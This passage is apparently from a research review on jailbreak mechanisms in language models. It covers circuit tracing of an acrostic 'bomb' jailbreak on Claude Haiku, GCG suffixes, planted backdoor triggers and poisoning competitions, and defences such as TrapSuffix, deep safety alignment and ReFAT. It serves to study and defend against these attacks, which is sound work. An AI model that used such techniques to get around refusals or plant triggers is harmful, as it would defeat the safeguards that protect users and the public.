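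Researchers built a substitute for the model's feed-forward computation out of 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable concept. They traced which features led to each word of the answer and checked the main steps by intervening in the real model. When someone asks Haiku directly how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and the word "make" together activate features for bomb-making. These activate features for harmful requests in general, which lead to a refusal.

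The jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of a short phrase and told the model to put the letters together and explain at once how to make one. Haiku wrote the word, gave one sentence of partial instructions, and then declined to go into detail. The model recognized the request only gradually:

| Point reached | What the features showed | Likelihood of refusing there |
|---|---|---|
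| End of the prompt | Each letter handled separately, with no representation of the whole word | The model begins to spell the word |
| After writing the word | Two harm-related features active, at about 30% and 10% of their level for the direct request | No strong route to a refusal |
| After restating the task | Bomb-making features at about 80% of their level for the direct request | About 5% |
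| Early in the instructions | Not traced | About 30% of continuations avoid the details |
| Start of the next sentence | Features for harmful requests combine with features for new sentences | The model declines |

The model therefore wrote "bomb" without first working out the whole word, because several small computations each favoured one letter. Writing the word still didn't prompt a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had represented "bomb" and the request for instructions separately but had not yet combined them. They tested this by activating a bomb-making feature at that point, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most.

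By the time the model had written that it was going to explain how to make a bomb, it had clearly detected the topic. It kept going because, once it had named an ingredient, nearly every likely continuation went on with the list until the clause or sentence ended. Lindsey and colleagues predicted from this that an answer with fewer natural stopping points would delay the refusal, and found that it did to some extent. This is the strongest point in their account by the tests used for the suffix studies, since they made the prediction before they saw the result.

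The account doesn't explain its most important step. When the researchers switched off the features for new sentences but held the model's attention fixed, the model refused outright. When they let attention change as well, it kept complying. The refusal at the sentence boundary therefore depends on attention, which their method takes as given. They also say that their tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that other jailbreaks probably work in other ways.

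A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) supports this. Two members of the team traced a variant that spelled the word with spaces between the letters. They expected the result to fall between those of the direct request and the successful jailbreak, but Haiku refused the variant more readily than the direct request, and bomb-making features seemed to play no part. Haiku even refused when the prompt asked how to detect a bomb, and its refusal wrongly implied that the user wanted to build one, apparently because the model had begun with words of refusal and had to finish the sentence with something it would refuse. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes as preliminary, and the tracing did not find what set off the refusal. Still, two prompts that look almost identical to a person can get opposite results for unrelated reasons.

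### Comparing the sequence with a suffix

A suffix leaves the harmful request in plain words at the front of the prompt, and the harmfulness scores suggest that the model usually recognizes it while reading. With the puzzle, Haiku had nothing harmful to recognize until it had written part of the answer. Its failure is closer to mismatched generalization, because the features that lead to refusal respond to a request to make a bomb, which the puzzle never stated plainly.

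Because of this difference, a monitor that looks for signs of harm in the user's message would catch many suffix attacks but would probably miss the puzzle, unless it also read the answer as the model wrote it.

Optimized and hand-written jailbreaks are more alike in what happens after the model's first words. Haiku's own sentence kept it on task, much as a prefilled opening does, and GPT-4 sometimes changed course in a similar way under AutoDAN's readable suffixes. But this effect can't fully explain how suffixes work, since a prefilled opening did not restore the attacks in Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout experiments.

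In both cases, information present in the model also doesn't get where it is needed. A suffix draws attention away from the request. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues' interpretation is that attention failed to join the word "bomb" to the request for instructions, though this is an inference because the tracing doesn't cover attention. The resemblance is loose, because a suffix seems to interrupt a signal that already exists, whereas in Haiku, on that interpretation, the combination that would have raised the signal had not yet formed.

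The best candidate for a common weakness is therefore that refusal depends on a signal being strong when the answer begins, and a model that starts answering without it tends to continue. The correction vectors, the shared components and the pressure on Haiku to finish its sentence all support this to some degree. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and the one production model studied provided a single successful example.

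Suffixes weaken that signal by taking over the template tokens. This mechanism seems more specific to suffixes and may not apply even to optimized strings placed before the request. Persuasion, changes of tense and hidden words appear to act earlier, by changing how the model interprets the request or whether it can read it.

### How typical suffixes are of attacks that work

Suffixes could still be a good stand-in for other attacks if defences that stop one kind of attack usually stop the others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

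Nasr and colleagues used GCG on only one of the 12 defences, which adds a protective prompt found by optimization. GCG succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against it. A second method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose attack prompts, reached 98%. So GCG can be about as strong as the alternative where it works. But the team calls current gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommends methods that write and revise ordinary text. Two of its members, Nasr and Carlini, also co-wrote the original GCG paper.

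The detector Data Sentinel looks for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Its developers had reported that it caught almost all attacks, including ones made with GCG. The reinforcement-learning attack got past it in every case, using readable text that redefined the model's task. Its resistance to GCG therefore gave defenders little indication of how it would handle this attack.

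They also compared people with an automated search in 29 scenarios, which involved prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This gap overstates people's advantage, because hundreds of them took part and the search had one attempt at each scenario. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search also used a language model to rewrite readable text, so the comparison doesn't directly test people against unreadable suffixes.

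Nasr and colleagues tested defended systems built on models as recent as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they measured only whether attacks succeeded. Comparing the attacks' effects inside a model could show whether they exploit the same weakness, but the comparisons by Ball, Kirch and Lindsey and their colleagues all use models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may have been trained on many of the older jailbreaks, so these results may not apply to them.

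Suffixes are useful for research even though they are a poor sample of real attacks. A suffix leaves the activations on the request unchanged, so any difference it makes must arise at later tokens. A cover story or a puzzle changes the request itself, and with it nearly everything the model computes. Researchers probably understand suffixes better than hand-written jailbreaks because suffixes are easier to study, which is a reason not to assume that they are typical.

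## Searching for triggers that were planted on purpose

The explanations from the experiments described so far can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows exactly what safety training got wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by causing a failure themselves. They fine-tune a model to produce a chosen behaviour in response to a chosen string, called the planted trigger. People who don't know the trigger then use a search method such as GCG to look for inputs that produce the behaviour, and the researchers compare the results with the trigger.

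Planting a trigger lets researchers test separately whether a string found by search causes the behaviour and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reveals why the model has the behaviour at all. Ordinary jailbreak studies can't easily separate these questions, and a success rate measures only the first. Planted triggers are the most direct test of the second because the researchers already know the cause and don't need to infer it from tokens or activations.

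### A thousand triggers in one model

The organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, ran this test on a large scale. A trojan is a planted trigger together with the behaviour it causes. The organizers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. In one example, the trigger was an innocent sentence about investing one's income and the target was a command that tampers with a computer's system files.

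Competitors received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the fine-tuning. For each of the other 80 targets, they could submit 20 guesses at its ten triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. The first, recall, measures how closely the guesses match the planted text:

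$$\text{recall for one target} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \max_{g \in G} \mathrm{BLEU}(g, t_j)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ are the planted triggers for the target, $G$ is the team's set of guesses, and BLEU measures shared word sequences, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. If a team guesses one of the ten triggers exactly and its closest guess for each of the other nine scores 0.1, its recall for that target is 0.19.

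The second score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), does not use the planted triggers. The organizers gave each guess to the model and used BLEU to compare the output with the target.

| Method | Match with planted triggers (recall) | Production of the target (REASR) |
|---|---|---|
| Three older search methods | 0.105 to 0.131 | 0.030 to 0.056 |
| GCG, original code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
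| ARCA, another gradient-based search | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | not reported |

The winning team's strings made the model produce the targets almost perfectly but matched the planted triggers no better than random sentences did. Random sentences score above zero because they share a few words with the triggers by chance.

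GCG's original code rarely produced the targets, so its low recall could simply mean that the search had failed. The winning entry is more informative because it clearly succeeded at producing the targets and still did not find the triggers. According to Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, no competitor identified the planted triggers.

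### Starting from the right answer

Straznickas and colleagues won the track for the smaller model. To see why recall was so low, they started GCG at the planted triggers and checked whether it moved away from them.

In the model used for the final ranking, about 33% of the planted triggers were local optima, meaning that GCG found no string with a lower loss when it started from them. In the model from the competition's practice phase, only 5.5% were. Fifty steps of GCG from the planted triggers lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model.

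Even with more computing power, a search using the same score would therefore still miss most of the planted triggers. Several teams tried changing the score. Maloyan and colleagues report that none of the versions they tried singled out the planted strings.

The ten planted strings are only a few of the many that cause the same behaviour, and some of the others may work for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning. Cherepanova and Zou used gibberish to make ordinary chat models, which had no planted triggers, reproduce chosen sentences. A useful control would be to run the winning search on the original Pythia model, which the competitors had, and count how many targets it could make that model produce.

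Another observation suggests that the found strings did exploit the planting to some extent. When Straznickas and colleagues searched for a trigger for one target starting from the known trigger for an unrelated target, the search was much faster and sometimes succeeded within one to three steps. They suspect that the fine-tuning created an internal connection between the trojans, though they did not investigate this. If they are right, a found string could exploit the planted weakness without resembling any planted trigger, and recall would not reflect this because it measures only textual similarity.

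The result also comes from unusual models, which the organizers had trained to resist standard searches. This training probably made the planted triggers harder to find than an accidental weakness would be. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap grows with the number of parameters but leaves the question for future research.

### Planted jailbreaks in five sibling models

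Each trigger in that competition produced one fixed text. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest closer to jailbreaking, in which a planted trigger switched off a model's refusals for any request. The organizers simulated a malicious annotator who adds a secret string to harmful requests and marks the compliant answer as the better one. They did this to a quarter of the safety training data for each of five copies of Llama-2-7B, using a different string for each copy.

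For each model, competitors had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The table shows average scores on the private test questions for the two best of the 12 valid submissions.

| Model | No string | Planted trigger | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 | −5.77 |
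| 2 | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 | −6.48 |
| 3 | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 | −4.94 |
| 4 | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 | −5.18 |
| 5 | 1.77 | −7.52 | −6.73 | −7.33 |

Kryštof Mitka, who came second, found the planted trigger for model 4 exactly and the one for model 5 except for its final exclamation mark. He and the winning team used information that a search for jailbreaks doesn't normally have. All five models came from the same base model, so a token in one model's trigger should have an unusual embedding in that model. An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The winners compared embeddings between every pair of models and, for each model, kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed strongly from those in all the other four. This cut a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for model 1.

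Mitka also used a hint from the organizers that some triggers were readable English. For model 5, only four word fragments stood out, and he guessed two more that would complete a phrase.

On models 1 and 4, the winners guided their search with gradients instead, much as GCG does. The strings they found shared no tokens with the planted triggers. On model 4, their string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did. On model 1, their string was far weaker than a planted trigger that was by far the strongest in the contest. A search based only on behaviour can therefore find a trigger that nobody planted and miss a much stronger planted one.

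The close matches therefore came from comparing weights, which the poisoned training had changed detectably. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several sibling models with different triggers. The changes may also be harder to detect in practice, since earlier work found that poisoning 5% of the data is enough for an attack.

### Recovery since 2024

Later methods recover short triggers much more reliably. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" in five models and ranked single tokens by how likely they were to belong to it. In all five, "seriously" ranked between second and fifth, mixed with related words such as "honest" and with apparent noise. A person reading the list would have a good clue but could not be sure which word came from the trigger.

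*CSO-LLM* (2026) introduced a stronger method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested it on models of up to 12 billion parameters. For the same three-token phrase, CSO recovered the trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and data, compared with 7 to 19 for a baseline method. When the trigger was a single token, both methods always found it. For "Briefly", which the researchers classed as a synonym trigger, CSO succeeded in 14 to 19 of 20 runs and the baseline never did.

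These results show that low recall is not inevitable. But a three-token phrase is much shorter than the full sentences in the Trojan Detection Challenge, so a method that succeeds on one may fail on the other.

*GPT, But Backwards* (2025) searches for the exact input that produced a known output. The method recovers some planted triggers, but it needs the model's numerical score for every possible next token, and these scores contain far more information about the input than the output text does.

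Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. He fixed his rule before building the triggers to test it on. In all 14 ordinary cases, on two small models, the rule's top-ranked token belonged to the planted phrase. The method failed in all 16 cases where an attacker adapted the fine-tuning to evade it. The trigger still left a trace in the weights of all eight models that Khilar checked for one, but the rule no longer picked it out.

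Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It samples text from the suspect model to recover poisoned training data that the model may have memorized. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models trained to write insecure code. A working trigger may still differ from the planted one, a distinction that the two scores in the Trojan Detection Challenge were meant to capture.

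The idea behind the scanner may not hold for every kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose planted behaviour appears when a user writes obsessively about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 random samples was related to the trigger. It was a plain question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have set off the behaviour. The paper's own method ranked this sample second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise, so it found the right topic but not the trigger.

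Adversarial strings that nobody planted remain a problem for all these methods. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) added a separate stage that rewords and perturbs the prompts to tell planted triggers from other adversarial strings, and they found this stage critical. The distinction can also be unclear inside the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words never used in the poisoning also produced harmful answers, apparently because the fine-tuning had taught the models to respond to something broader than the planted string.

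The gap has narrowed for planted phrases of one to three tokens, but none of these studies reliably recovers a sentence-length trigger from the model's behaviour alone. When the methods do well, they often rely on traces left by the planting, such as shifted weights or memorized training data.

### Traps for the search

Developers can also plant strings they want an attacker to find. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) chose 100 trap strings that are rare in ordinary text, then fine-tuned three open models so that a search for jailbreaks would either get stuck on useless suffixes or succeed only with suffixes that contain trap tokens, which a defender could trace.

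The fine-tuning adds several terms to the training loss. The first compares a random suffix $S$ with a version $S'$ in which trap tokens replace some of the original ones:

$$\max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}(Q, S') - \mathcal{L}(Q, S) + \gamma\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(Q, S)$ is the score that GCG tries to lower for a harmful request $Q$. The term is zero only when the trapped version scores lower than the original by at least the margin $\gamma$, so training on it steers the search toward trap tokens. A second term keeps the trapped version's score from falling so far that the model gives a harmful answer. A third makes the gradient favour trap tokens. The fourth term trains the model to give a harmless answer without refusal phrases when a trap is present, so that an attacker who only checks for those phrases stops too early.

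Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each. They report an average attack success rate of 53% without the defence and 1% with it. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", but the 0.01 in the results is a fraction.) For this figure, they count a jailbreak as defeated if its suffix contains a trap token, even when the model gave a harmful answer. They separately count 124 jailbreaks, 109 of them traceable. If these come from the same 1,500 attempts, as the matching numbers suggest, the models gave harmful answers to about 8% of the attempts. One attack produced 91 of the traceable jailbreaks, and the defenders could trace 18 of the 33 jailbreaks from the other four.

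The defence is a planted-trigger experiment in reverse, because its designers tried hard to make the search find their strings. Even so, when Du and colleagues ran GCG against the full defence on 25 requests, only 24% of the resulting suffixes contained a trap token. In another test, 64% did, although the attacker was deliberately avoiding a fifth of the traps. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but in both tests many searches produced suffixes with no trap token.

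An attacker who avoided every trap produced suffixes without any trap tokens, and none worked. Du and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning makes the search harder everywhere, including away from the traps. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. In their comparison of different versions of the defence, GCG succeeded on only four of the 25 requests (16%) with no defence. Success also stayed at zero when they removed any one or two of the four trap terms, although the share of suffixes with trap tokens fell by at least half. The traps may therefore not be what stops the attacks. Testing a model fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions would show how much the extra training contributes by itself.

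### What a found string reflects

A suffix found on a defended model could reflect the defence, the habits of the search, or a weakness that existed before the defence. The TrapSuffix results contain traces of all three. A trap token in a suffix comes from the defence. But Du and colleagues also took suffixes containing trap tokens from a defended Qwen model and tried them on Yi-1.5-9B, which has no traps. They worked on 51% of requests, compared with 25% for suffixes from the undefended Qwen model. When the suffixes came from Llama-3 instead, the rate fell from 47% for the undefended model to 11% for the defended one. A suffix can therefore contain marks of one model's defence and still get past another model's refusals, perhaps because Yi's refusals are easy to disturb.

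Researchers could separate the three sources by running the same search on a model before and after adding the defence, and then again with the trap tokens forbidden. Tokens that appear only after the defence is added would come from the defence. To separate the effects of the search from those of the original weakness, researchers would again need to compare the results with suffixes optimized to produce harmless text.

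The same question applies to models without planted triggers. If developers train a model on known adversarial suffixes, a later search may find a different kind of string. That string would show what the extra training left uncovered, but it might reveal little about why the model was vulnerable in the first place.

### When nobody planted the flaw

Unlike the failures in all these experiments, the failures of ordinary safety training were not planted by anyone and may have no single trigger. It may then make no sense to ask whether a suffix matches the true cause word for word. If a model fails because a suffix can take over the template tokens, every suffix that does so is a real example of the flaw, even if no two share a word.

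Low recall in the Trojan Detection Challenge is therefore not evidence that GCG suffixes mislead researchers about refusal. A planted trigger is narrow, whereas a general weakness in refusal may be much broader and so easier for a search to find. Some planted behaviours are also broad. The model that responds to obsessive writing about fiction has no single trigger string to recover, so a method that finds the right topic reveals something true about the model.

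In the competition, a specific text caused the output, the competitors knew exactly what that output was, and they had the original model for comparison. The strings they found still revealed almost nothing about the text's wording. Someone studying a jailbreak suffix has none of these advantages, so the words in the suffix are weak evidence about the flaw, even when the attack works every time.

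Comparing the internal effects of planted triggers and adversarial suffixes would be fairer than comparing their text. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that planted triggers make a model's activations on harmful requests resemble its activations on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar change with one adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B, so the two kinds of string may have the same effect. But a component that responds to a trigger doesn't necessarily produce the behaviour. In the models *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied, which switch language after a planted trigger, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

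Rando and colleagues have released their poisoned models, and model 4 would suit an experiment that combines both ideas because it has a planted trigger and a stronger string that shares no token with it. A researcher could use activation patching to find which components each string depends on to stop refusals. If the components are the same, the search found the planted weakness through different words. If they differ, it found a second weakness, which may come from ordinary safety training or from the poisoning itself. Running the stronger string on the other four poisoned models would help identify the source, since a weakness from ordinary training should appear in all five. None of the competition entries relied solely on this kind of internal analysis.

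## Repairs built on what the attacks showed

Researchers who plant a trigger know what causes the failure they are studying. When ordinary safety training fails, researchers have to infer the cause, but they can test their explanation by building a repair on it. If the explanation is right, the repair should also weaken other attacks that depend on the same cause. Two groups tried this in 2024. One based its repair on the observation that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, and the other used the refusal direction.

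### How deep safety training goes

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training, begin every answer with a refusal phrase. On the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, the phrase "I apologize, but I cannot" cut Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training could therefore make a model seem safe by changing only how its answers begin.

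To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they compared each chat model with its base model while both read the same harmful answers. At each position $k$ in an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token diverge:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

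The sum is zero when the models agree exactly. In both families it was much larger over the first few tokens than later. So well into a harmful answer, the chat model predicts much the same continuation as a model without refusal training, which is why prefilling works.

Qi and colleagues trace the concentration of safety changes in the early positions of a response to how developers train the models. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learnt to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for what would have followed one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, also describes safety changes that concentrate in early positions and barely affect later ones.

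This pattern may not be specific to safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that the gap between fine-tuned and base models also shrinks over the course of ordinary answers. Chat training in general seems to change openings most, and measuring the same gap on harmless requests would show how much of the early divergence is related to refusal. Either way, the later part of a harmful answer has little protection.

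*Any-Depth Alignment* found, from activations partway through harmful answers, that the model's detection of harm is not shallow even though its behaviour is. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, use "shallow" differently, to describe models that reject harmful requests without reasoning about what makes them harmful. That account fits attacks that disguise the request better than attacks that prefill the answer.

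### Teaching a model to change course

The repair follows from the fact that the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose safety training cuts the first probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful answer becomes very rare, but anyone who can supply the first token still gets the rest 90% of the time.

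Qi and colleagues therefore trained on the second factor as well. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and built examples in which the answer begins harmfully, breaks off and turns into a refusal. Half the time the harmful part was empty, and otherwise it was 1 to 100 tokens long. The resulting text isn't coherent, and no annotator would write it. They mixed in ordinary requests paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's own original answers, to preserve its usefulness, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered under each attack, as judged by GPT-4.

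| Attack | Test requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

A repeated sampling attack draws many answers under different randomness settings and keeps the most harmful one. Neither this attack nor GCG resembles the training examples, so the diagnosis predicts the gains against both.

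The repair works less well against suffixes than against prefilling, though. The repaired model recovers from almost every agreeable opening that someone types in directly, but on HEx-PHI suffixes still succeeded half as often as they had before the repair. If a suffix contributed only the opening, it should have failed about as often as prefilling did. The result agrees with the knockout experiments of Ben-Tov and colleagues, where a prefilled opening couldn't replace what the suffix did to the template tokens.

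Qi and colleagues ran ten new searches against the repaired model, rather than only replaying old suffixes, and averaged the three most successful, which is a fairly demanding test. But the searches kept GCG's usual target, an agreeable opening to the model's response, and the repair makes that opening less useful to an attacker. Qi and colleagues concede that attacks may succeed if they are designed with the repair in mind and aim at something else.

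The repair slightly lowered the measured quality of the model's answers to ordinary requests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares those answers with an older OpenAI model's, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The test is a poor measure of needless refusals, because those mostly occur on harmless requests that look dangerous.

Qi and colleagues also tested the diagnosis in a separate fine-tuning experiment. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, and the repaired model still reached 55.2%. They then fine-tuned the original model with a strong limit on how far its predictions for the first five tokens could move and a weak limit on later ones. The rate reached only 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when the weak limit applied at every position, so most of the protection does seem to depend on the first few tokens, at least in Llama-2. A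 strong limit at every position kept the rate at 0.5%, but the model then also learnt less from harmless training data. The loss was modest for writing database queries but severe in maths, where the model got 2.1% of problems right, compared with 37.4% when only the first five tokens were strongly limited.

### What later tests of the repair found

The best check on this repair comes from a rival paper, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). Xie, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of four open models on the same refusal data, one in the ordinary way and one with harmful openings added, as Qi and colleagues had done. The difference between the versions shows what the openings contribute.

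| Model | Prefilling, ordinary training | Prefilling, openings added | GCG, ordinary training | GCG, openings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% | 3.0% | 62% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 64.5% | 0.2% | 42% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 0.6% | 78% | 40% |
| Gemma-7B | 10.0% | 0.2% | 40% | 2% |

Prefilling almost stopped working on all four models, while protection against suffixes ranged from slight on Llama-3 to nearly complete on Gemma. Against a request disguised as a programming task, the openings made no difference on Gemma (73.9% in both versions) and raised the attack's success rate on Mistral from 77.5% to 92.5%. The openings did not increase needless refusals. On Llama-3, the ordinary version refused 39.5% of harmless but risky-sounding requests and the version with openings refused 20.0%, but the comparison does not include the original model.

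An earlier version of *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach et al., 2025) reports a better result against suffixes. The repair reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 51.0% to 1.6%. The 51.0% has a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so some searches must have worked very well and others hardly at all. Qi and colleagues kept only their three best searches, which probably explains much of the gap between 1.6% and their 19.0%.

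Support also comes from a method that doesn't start from harmful openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version on three models, measuring how strongly each suppresses unsafe text at every position. Staged training raised average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, and resistance to prefilling also rose. Deeper suppression again came with greater resistance, though staged training may have changed other things too.

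*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* found that prefilling was still consistently effective against all the major open-weight models it tested. This is not strong evidence against the repair, since the developers of those models may never have used it.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

The second repair rests on the bolder claim that very different attacks all work by removing the refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They studied GCG, a genetic search, hand-written templates, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. For each attack on each of three models, they computed the average change in activations across the successful prompts. These changes pointed away from refusal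 far more than expected by chance, which they estimated with a control direction computed from random groups of prompts.

While a model processed a successful attack prompt, they then reset its position along the refusal direction to the average for harmful requests without an attack, leaving everything else unchanged. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks. This is close to the experiment that Arditi and colleagues left undone, and it is good evidence that these attacks work only if they lower the refusal signal. It doesn't show that they all lower it in the same way. A persuasive cover story might do so by changing how the model understands the request, and a suffix by drawing attention away from the request, but the reset would defeat both.

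A further argument, from Yu and colleagues, is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions and found that the one taken from the last few layers was close to the most damaging change possible. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions rarely align with anything that matters, so doing more damage than 99 of them is weak evidence for that claim.

Their repair, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), simulates the attack during fine-tuning. For a randomly chosen half of the harmful training requests, they subtract the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and train the model to refuse anyway, so the model must learn to refuse on some other basis. Because fine-tuning changes the activations, they recompute the difference every four steps from 32 requests of each kind.

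Each ReFAT training step takes 1.5 forward passes, compared with 2,566 for R2D2, an older method that runs GCG during training. The table compares ReFAT with plain refusal training on the same data and with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which searches for the most harmful small change to the input embeddings without assuming anything about a refusal direction.

| Attack and model | Original | Refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
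|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Llama-3-8B | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| GCG, Mistral-7B | 63.5% | 57.5% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| GCG, Gemma-7B | 61.4% | 54.7% | 14.9% | 11.6% |
| Direction removed, Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Direction removed, Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 67.2% | 21.1% |
| Direction removed, Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 64.4% | 18.8% |

Plain refusal training did little against suffixes, so the improvement came from the simulated removal. The simulated removal also cut PAIR's success rate by about half or more on every model, compared with plain training. It helped less against hand-written templates, and not at all on Gemma, because plain training had already lowered the success rate there to 9.9%.

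The side effects look small in the authors' own tests. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by less than a point. Mistral became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound risky, answering 88.4% of them instead of 92.4%, but plain refusal training had the same effect. These requests came from XSTest, a benchmark that also supplied 150 of the training examples, so the figures may make the method look better than it is.

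Yu and colleagues ran the attacks with their standard settings, so they didn't test the repair against attackers who adapt to it. The suffixes that still worked on the repaired Llama-3 often pushed it into answering in another language or in slang, unlike the plain English instructions used to find the refusal direction. This looks like mismatched generalization again, this time in the repair.

### How that training fared elsewhere

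Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained ReFAT at its published settings on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to compare it with their own defence. Their composite score combines resistance to attack, coherence, retained knowledge and avoidance of needless refusals. ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of the eight. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced average harm after an edit that removes the refusal direction only from 0.80 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it raised harm under prefilling from 0.10 to 0.53. Needless refusals stayed low.

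The attacker in these tests adapts to some extent, because it re-estimates the refusal direction on the defended model and picks the layer where removing it does the most damage. But four of the five attacks edit the model's weights and the fifth is prefilling, so the tests don't measure robustness to suffixes. The result does suggest that the training often fails at its immediate aim of making refusal survive the loss of the direction. Xie and colleagues had similar trouble when they recomputed the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do. Removing the direction from the resulting Llama-3 model still worked 75.8% of the time, but when they computed the direction once before training, the model withstood removal almost completely.

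With that fixed direction, they also ran the most informative experiment on either diagnosis. They trained Llama-3-8B with harmful openings, with the refusal direction removed at random layers and tokens, with both, and with neither:

| Training | Prefilling | Direction removed | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62% |
| Harmful openings | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50% |
| Direction removed in training | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50% |
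| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% |

Each repair fixes the weakness it was designed for and leaves the other untouched. Neither does much against suffixes alone, but together they nearly stop them. This suggests that a suffix can succeed either by producing an agreeable opening or by weakening the refusal signal, and often needs to do only one. If so, each diagnosis is correct about part of the attack, and Yu and colleagues' claim that removing the refusal direction is the general mechanism is too strong.

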